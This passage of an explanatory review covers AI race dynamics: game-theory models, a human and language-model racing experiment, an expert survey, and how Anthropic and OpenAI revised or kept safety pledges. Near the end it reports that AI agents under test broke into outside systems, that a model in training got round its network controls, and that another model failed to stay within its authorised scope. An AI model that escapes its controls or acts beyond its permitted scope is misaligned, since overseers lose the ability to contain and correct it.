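| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that each new lab brings its own compute and that the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, labs may slow down as rivals join, but the overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. Taken by itself, this result favours having fewer developers, which would bring the industry closer to a monopoly.

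### Restraint by one, openness by all, and the White House Accord

If only one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06% share, it achieves about a quarter of what the rule would. Its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. But rivals don't always slow down in response. When one lab slows slightly, they slow too if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. Gan's chosen values lie exactly on the boundary between these cases.

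Open publication does much better, at least in an ideal form where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead and there is no race. Each lab's research also moves every lab forward, so a lab weighs all the added danger against its own gain. The labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone imposing it.

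Gan calls this a benchmark. In practice, labs publish late, which gives them a head start, and they keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The model covers only the danger of losing control over AI, so it leaves out people who would use published findings to do harm. The result is a weak argument for releasing today's AI models, but it shows how strongly the race depends on private leads.

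On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. Making the accord law wouldn't change that incentive.

The accord could still make the race less deadly. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research. A common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4.1%. These figures show the effect of more safety spending, which the accord may or may not produce. The model does not include audits or measure how well they work.

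Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. That result depends partly on the model's assumption that labs fix their research shares once and can't punish a rival that breaks its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and in the middle range a pledge can hold if each firm sees the other's progress soon enough. So the case against pledges is much stronger where cheating is hard to detect.

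### Where Gan's numbers fail

All these percentages start from a scenario and an assumed research share of 50%, but for some inputs no strength of contest would make racing labs choose that share. One example is a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is packed into less time, so a lab can escape more of it by hurrying, and 50% is no longer a stable choice. When Gan keeps the original contest strength instead, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race faster, with their research share at the 95% limit.

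It also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Labs would then go beyond a 50% share even if speed didn't improve their odds of winning, so the contest is no longer needed to explain the race. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians below this threshold, at 5% to 10%, but those answers don't assume a full-speed race and so should be lower than the chance at full speed. It fails too if a year's pause at the start would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from using capable AI rather than from training something stronger.

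The direction of the results is more robust than their size. With a takeoff of 36 months, a common rule still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%, and removing the contest still achieves most of that reduction. But the results depend on the assumption that waiting improves safety. If the labs learned nothing by waiting, a slower takeoff would only expose them to danger for longer, and they would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule. The labs' payoffs also leave out income from customers, which is why they can put 95% of their compute into research and leave customers with none. That would hurt a real company.

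### Two verdicts on states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Two papers that directly model states reach almost opposite conclusions.

A numerical example illustrates Tan's "suicide region". Suppose that launching an AI costs 10, and that the AI is equally likely to work as intended or to cause a disaster that costs each player 100. The winner takes the whole prize. A player who launches expects half the value of the prize, minus 10 for the launch and 50 for the possible disaster. A player whose rival launches first expects to lose 50. Launching is therefore better than being beaten if the prize is worth more than 20, but it brings an expected gain only if the prize is worth more than 120. Between those values lies the suicide region, where a player launches despite expecting a loss. If the disaster cost 1,000, the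 region would extend from 20 to 1,020.

If both players' losses are counted, a launch isn't worthwhile until the prize reaches 220. Under Tan's formulas, making the players wait that long requires either a liability of 200, twice each player's loss from the disaster, or guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the prize. He accepts that nobody could post a deposit worth twice the losses from a global disaster, and recommends smaller liabilities as a partial deterrent.

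Fear can even hasten a launch. If a player believes that its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%, it will launch for a prize of 10, where it would otherwise need 20, because going first also seems to protect the world. The worse the disaster, the stronger this motive becomes. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a smaller accident that frightens everyone, would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

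*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that a ban on developing superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C may be far greater than 1.

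When two states are equally capable and the winner gains everything, the paper's formulas give two thresholds at the lowest level of uncertainty it plots. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too once C exceeds about 1.6, but if its rival races, it should pause only once C exceeds about 8.9. Both states therefore race when C is below 1.6 and pause when it is above 8.9, whatever they expect of each other. Between the thresholds, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

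They also fall, to about 0.8 and 2.2, when uncertainty doubles. In the paper's equations somebody always wins, and the uncertainty only makes it harder to predict who, although the paper describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

Two equal states could agree to pause when C is 2, but unequal states might not. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. The leader would then pause whatever the laggard did, but the laggard would race because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake.

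The paper's numbers show why its conclusion differs from Tan's. When two equal states race, each wins half the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. A state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning to 18%, but the chance of catastrophe only falls to about 12%, since its reckless rival will probably win. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if catastrophe would be terrible. In Tan's model, holding back doesn't reduce the danger at all, so no catastrophe is bad enough to justify it. If the rival is pausing, however, racing raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 12%, so fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to pause too. Tan's players never face this choice, because his model leaves out the possibility that neither launches.

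The moratorium model, by contrast, makes a pause look too easy to sustain. It assumes that the pause removes all the danger, causes no delay and still ends with one state safely winning. A real ban would leave some risk and postpone the benefits, so the fear needed to sustain it would be greater than these thresholds.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites open letters by researchers, American opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new government institutes for AI safety as evidence that governments are increasingly that afraid. These show concern, but none of them measures how leaders in Washington or Beijing weigh a catastrophe against defeat. More fear would help a moratorium only if each government also thought that the other might stop. If neither did, they would be in the race that Tan describes, where a government that trusted its own safety work more than its rival's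 would respond to greater fear by launching sooner.

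## What do experiments and expert surveys add to the models?

In most of these models, a big enough danger makes the players slow down. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people do the same.

### A race for £2

The two researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished; most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

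Each player took the part of a company racing a rival for "technological supremacy". In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment, and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could time a final dash. (The instructions gave the average length as ten rounds. It was really nine, a slip the researchers noticed only afterwards.)

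Players earned tokens worth 2p each. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 tokens, or £2, and tied companies got half each. In each round, players also got 1 token each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Everyone also received £2 for finishing, and the bonus on top of that was capped at £5.

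Choosing Unsafe therefore earned more in every round, whatever the rival did. At the end, however, a winner or a tied player, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

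Even at the highest risk, players had an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 tokens each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once and the other never responds, the extra half-step wins the whole prize, with a 10% chance of a setback. That player can expect about 99 tokens. If both choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect about 7.

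### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered their main predictions so that no one could choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's general taste for risk to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. A winner with the average record would have faced a 33% chance of a setback in the 60% group and 51% in the 90% group, so players accepted much more danger for the same prize. The study was too small to rule out a slight effect of risk, but a large one would probably have shown up.

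Before the race, the researchers measured each player's taste for risk by offering a choice of six gambles, from a guaranteed 28 tokens to an even chance of 2 or 70. Players who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the table of averages is clear.) The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for sex, age, nationality and taste for risk. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, but 23% of the 60% group. So there is only weak evidence that the level of risk affected players' choices.

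### Rivals and laggards

After both predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence, because anyone who searches long enough will find something by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals' last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rivals, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The p-value was 0.002, which means a link at least this strong would appear by chance in only about two in a thousand studies if none existed. Some teams in Han's earlier model also copy a rival's last move.

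The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis, which doesn't let the effect of being behind depend on previous choices, finds no tendency for players who are behind to take more risks.

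The effect of position is hard to isolate, partly because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to choose Unsafe anyway. In the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, the patterns for the rival's last move and for position both narrowly miss significance (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064). It is plausible that falling behind makes people reckless, since the runner-up in Armstrong and colleagues' model also takes less care than the leader, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

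Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure, not just individual risk. But they acknowledge as a limitation that every player in the study had a rival and every pair raced for the same prize. Measuring the effect of competition would require another group that played alone or for a smaller prize. The Future of Life Institute funded Han's part of the work.

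The players' situation was very different from a company's. They had £2 and twenty minutes at stake, and they answered to nobody, while a chief executive has a board, investors and staff, who may push for speed or for care. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to weigh harm to the public. Most importantly, safety was slow under the rules of the game, so the experiment can show only how people act once they have been told that safety work holds them back, not whether it really holds a company back. The experiment is useful on that narrower question, because the players seem to have watched their rivals more closely than their own chances of losing everything.

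### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had the same game played by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each of the seven models played about thirty races against a copy of itself. Most were small, fast versions. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

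For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give the share of Unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
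| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while people's choices hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. At its main settings, an evolutionary model of the game predicts Unsafe rates of 99%, 98% and 2% across the three risk levels, which are very different from the human rates.

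GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average but doesn't play like a person. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict each next choice from the state of the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in its predictions for people, 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. But even for people, the program scored only 54%, where guessing would score 50%, so most of their behavior remains unexplained.

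People also varied much more than Claude Opus 5 did. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of 760 players into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but the Claude Opus 5 players showed only two.

The models were very sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying how much risk the company's executive liked to take. Changing that line from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own taste for risk, as measured by the gambles, was almost unrelated to how they played.

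Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size, as it would if each extra rival simply made the race more dangerous. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were far higher than its 54% in pairs, but the researchers ran no matching two-player races. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so any of these changes could explain the difference. The test was also small, with ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

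Falling behind had no consistent effect in these groups. With no executive described, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a bold executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal comes from a problem that also affects the human results, which is that a player who often chooses Unsafe tends to be in front.

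The models may not have understood the race either. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices could also depend on whether the letter P or Q stood for Safe.

None of this is evidence about how executives behave, and Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory. The findings would be relevant to real companies if they let AI systems make such decisions. The choice of model and the wording of its instructions might then affect safety more than the size of the danger does.

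### What 272 experts expect

Another way to learn about the race is to ask people who study it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

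For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm that AI might cause within five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They rated only risks in fields they said they knew. "Competitive dynamics" covered developers or states that race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" covered the concentration of power and resources among those who own or can use powerful AI, and the resulting inequality.

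| | Competitive dynamics | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who claimed the field | 68 | 80 |
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new safeguards | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with practical safeguards | about 7% | about 11% |

Both risks were among the five most severe in the survey, and the difference between them is too small to matter. The experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk from racing more than the risk from concentrated power. One argued that the organisations building AI are also the best placed to benefit from it, which would be hard to change with technical measures alone. But the survey described the safeguards only as "pragmatic and cost-effective", so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

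In the survey, "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. One expert could have had a financial crash in mind and another a dictatorship, so the 18% chance of catastrophe from power centralisation is not the chance that somebody gains a substrate monopoly. The experts also considered suppliers of computing and data to be among the parties least exposed to AI risks, and gave them comparatively little responsibility for addressing those risks. This seems to conflict with the fear of a substrate monopoly, although the category included both owners of data centres and companies that only supply data.

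The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. The ranges in the table show the uncertainty in the average, and individual answers varied more widely. Power centralisation has the wider range even though more experts claimed expertise in it, which suggests that their views were further apart. Saeri and colleagues list it among the risks that caused more disagreement because there is no past record from which to estimate them. They set a standard for consensus on who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but not on severity.

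Specialists may also overrate the dangers they study. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Competitive dynamics, which specialists in that area had rated among the most severe risks, was not among the top five.

The way the researchers recruited their panel could also have pushed the figures up. They invited people from a list of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, asked them to suggest colleagues, approached others through their networks, and accepted volunteers. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey, and those most worried about AI may have been the most likely to reply. Saeri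 and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. They add that their averages agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that would still be true if the right figure were 2%.

The panel's agreement with the race models is not independent support for them, because many of the experts probably knew the models and Han is one of the survey's 188 authors. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% lived in North America or Europe and only 8% in Asia, so few could speak about competition from the Chinese side. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the survey mostly records outsiders' views of those companies.

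## Have AI companies traded safety for speed?

Fernández Domingos and Han told their players that safety would slow them down, but real companies have begun to quantify the burden. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute, Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). (The breach was one of several in 2026 in which AI agents under test got into outside systems.) Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post by a critic of the company, quotes the warning.

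So a company has something to gain by skimping on safety, but it is harder to show that any company has done so. A company might drop a safeguard because it found that the safeguard didn't work, or pause because an accident left it no choice.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-documented case of a company weakening a promise is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. If the safeguards fell behind, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a similar commitment "not to train or deploy models capable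 of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

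Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

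Anthropic puts more weight on rivals in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which describes a "collective action problem". If one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

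Competition is the most important part of this explanation. Anthropic had dealt with doubt about the thresholds by adding the safeguards anyway, so that doubt didn't force it to give up the pledge. The impossible security standard didn't force it to either, because a company that can't meet a standard can stop. Stopping looks like a mistake only if rivals would carry on, which is the problem that the race models describe.

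The Wall Street Journal also blamed competitive pressure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought this explanation left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong", and reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its word. Defenders of the change point out the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy if rivals didn't make similar commitments. Critics reply that the pledge read as unconditional. The opening sentence of the 2025 version supports the critics' reading, because it states the commitment without mentioning rivals.

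The timing is also suggestive. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The old rules may therefore have been close to requiring something expensive. This is consistent with the view that Anthropic dropped a constraint before it tightened, but also with the company's own account that it wanted to rewrite the rules before reaching the higher levels. Anthropic says it rejected the option of keeping the pledge and quietly defining those levels so that they were easy to meet, because that would have undermined the policy's purpose.

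### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. Such models either could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that a steady pace wouldn't count as doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

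In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will match their level of safety, delaying if necessary. It also promises to try seriously to copy any competitor's safeguard that is better and costs no more, but it doesn't commit to delaying for this.

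The first promise is close to what the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is to take as much care as its lead allows. The second offers restraint in return for restraint, as the pacing firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But neither applies if a rival is close behind and Anthropic can't tell how careful that rival is, which is probably the usual situation. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

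Two earlier revisions made the policy easier to meet. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late, and it argued that the shorter interval made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. In May 2025, the month it first put its third level of safeguards into force, it decided that this level need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that people who wanted help with weapons were more likely to get round the controls on a public model than to steal a copy through an employee. Both arguments are reasonable, and Anthropic did not mention rivals in either, but a company that writes its own rules can usually find a reasonable argument for relaxing an inconvenient one.

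### A clause about dangerous rivals

OpenAI has a comparable policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version, it wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

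These conditions allow more than they appear to. Suppose a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons. A second such model may add little to the danger, so OpenAI could honestly conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would hardly increase the overall risk. The last condition would then require OpenAI to be only slightly more careful than the rival. If every other company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer's safeguards would determine the minimum for the rest.

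One argument for the clause is that a safeguard protects nobody if it only sends dangerous users to an unguarded competitor, and the careful company loses customers. The promise to announce any adjustment also makes the clause easier to police than a silent change of practice. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, so the wording may not last. When it applied the framework to its Astra model on 1 September, it concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards rather than weaker ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the first time the company had used that level for any model.

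The evidence of shorter testing is weaker. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the 2025 framework came soon after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The cause could be haste, but it could also be automation, since the framework relies on automated tests supplemented by deeper reviews. Shorter reviews reduce safety only if they miss more problems. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and made this a voluntary consideration. This clearly reduces required testing, though nothing in the report ties the change to a particular rival.

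In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Almost none acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment. Failing to mention a risk doesn't prove that a company cuts corners, and several frontier developers, including Anthropic, were missing from the sample because they weren't publicly traded. When Anthropic later listed its risks for investors, it included the danger that safety work would slow it down.

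### Pauses that followed accidents

OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most advanced models in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after a model in training got round its network controls, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The 11-day figure comes from *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on OpenAI's November safety statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

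OpenAI also abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

OpenAI says that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). If so, the company paused after a serious failure despite the pressure to race, whereas a player who expects rivals to launch regardless, as in Tan's model, might have carried on. But a company whose model has just got past its controls has to find the fault whatever its rivals do, if only because the next failure could bring lawsuits or tougher regulation. The pause is therefore weak evidence about how the company weighs safety when there is no emergency.

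The changes that OpenAI made afterwards are better evidence, because the company says they continue to slow its releases. IT之家 reports that frontier models in training no longer have live access to the internet, and that a "control room" can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Researchers must also provide stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout its training.

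Anthropic interrupted some of its work too. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's later delay is harder to explain as damage control. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of data.) He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained numbers needed to copy it. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that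 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related work.

Amodei said the company delayed because the next generation required better alignment and security than it had at the time. The pledge that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier rested on much the same reasoning. Without that pledge, the delay was voluntary, and nobody could have held the company to it or can hold it to the next one.

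Tech Trenches raises several objections. No outsider saw the original November date, and none will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The company had also already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors. Meanwhile it kept selling models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The share price rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, though an index was adding the company that day, which would have pushed the price up anyway.

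A false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did delay something. But the reason the company gave there was to protect its weights from theft, and those weights are also among its most valuable property. An ordinary company might delay a product to stop competitors from stealing it. The part of the delay used to improve alignment is a clearer sacrifice.

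Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when rivals are so close. In Gan's model, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5, so a six-week lead would multiply them by only about 1.1, turning an even contest into one of roughly 53 to 47. This rough check suggests that losing six weeks would reduce a lab's chances, but only modestly.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic may have given up more. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic began its longest delay in the same month that it dropped its pledge. But a company can still use a model it keeps from customers to build the next one, so holding it back doesn't necessarily slow development. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, such a delay lengthens the period in which rivals can't see a company's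 progress.

Anthropic has begun to limit that use as well. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it bars the model from research on more capable successors, except for safety research. That period is short, and since Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, the limit is only as strict as the company wants it to be. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment.

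### Did rivals speed up?

One company's pause would achieve little if it let rivals pull ahead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its training run. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), some commentators took the releases as proof that Google wasn't slowing down.

The releases don't show that Google sped up, because a company starts work on a model months before releasing it. Google had probably trained much of the Gemini 4 family before OpenAI's halt in September, and certainly before Anthropic disclosed its delay in late October. For the same reason, Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 two days after the failure that stopped OpenAI isn't evidence of how Anthropic responded to that failure.

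A rival that responded to a pause would start its next training run earlier or move more compute into research. Outsiders can rarely see either, and the pauses are so recent that the resulting models might not appear until 2027. So there is almost no good evidence on whether rivals sped up. Companies' public statements are easier to observe. On the day Amodei announced his delay, OpenAI called for limits on everyone, including itself.

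### From an open letter to an accord

Attempts at a joint slowdown began with an employees' letter in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, as Fudenberg and Koh note. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. That is a smaller request than a slowdown, but a lasting slowdown would need such tools.

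Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. The news agency ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* listed three steps that Amodei proposed: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate, which depends largely on talks between the United States and China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

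The first step is the easiest to take alone. As Fudenberg and Koh suggest, it could make the second possible by exposing cheating early. An evaluator inside Anthropic could also have answered Tech Trenches by confirming when the company had planned to start pretraining and what it did with the extra weeks.

The White House Accord followed on 29 September. It does not limit the companies' speed, and its four layers of safety controls and audits carry no penalties, as Gan points out.

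By the end of November, the companies still knew little about one another's safety standards. OpenAI complained then that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. It and its main American competitors had signed the Accord two months earlier. The Accord had not yet solved the problem that makes each company afraid to slow down first, but audits take time to arrange, so this doesn't prove that it has failed.

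### What Anthropic and OpenAI want now

On 30 November both companies asked for more. Amodei presented his essay as a sequel to the September one, Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). He set out five principles for legislation and asked Congress to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that he compared this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

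While people still do most of the research, barring a company from using a model in that work for two months would slow it only a little. As models take over more of the work, the same wait would remove more of the company's research capacity, so it would slow research more as the danger grows. Enforcing the wait would require someone to check what a company does with its own models on its own computers, which is much harder than checking what it sells.

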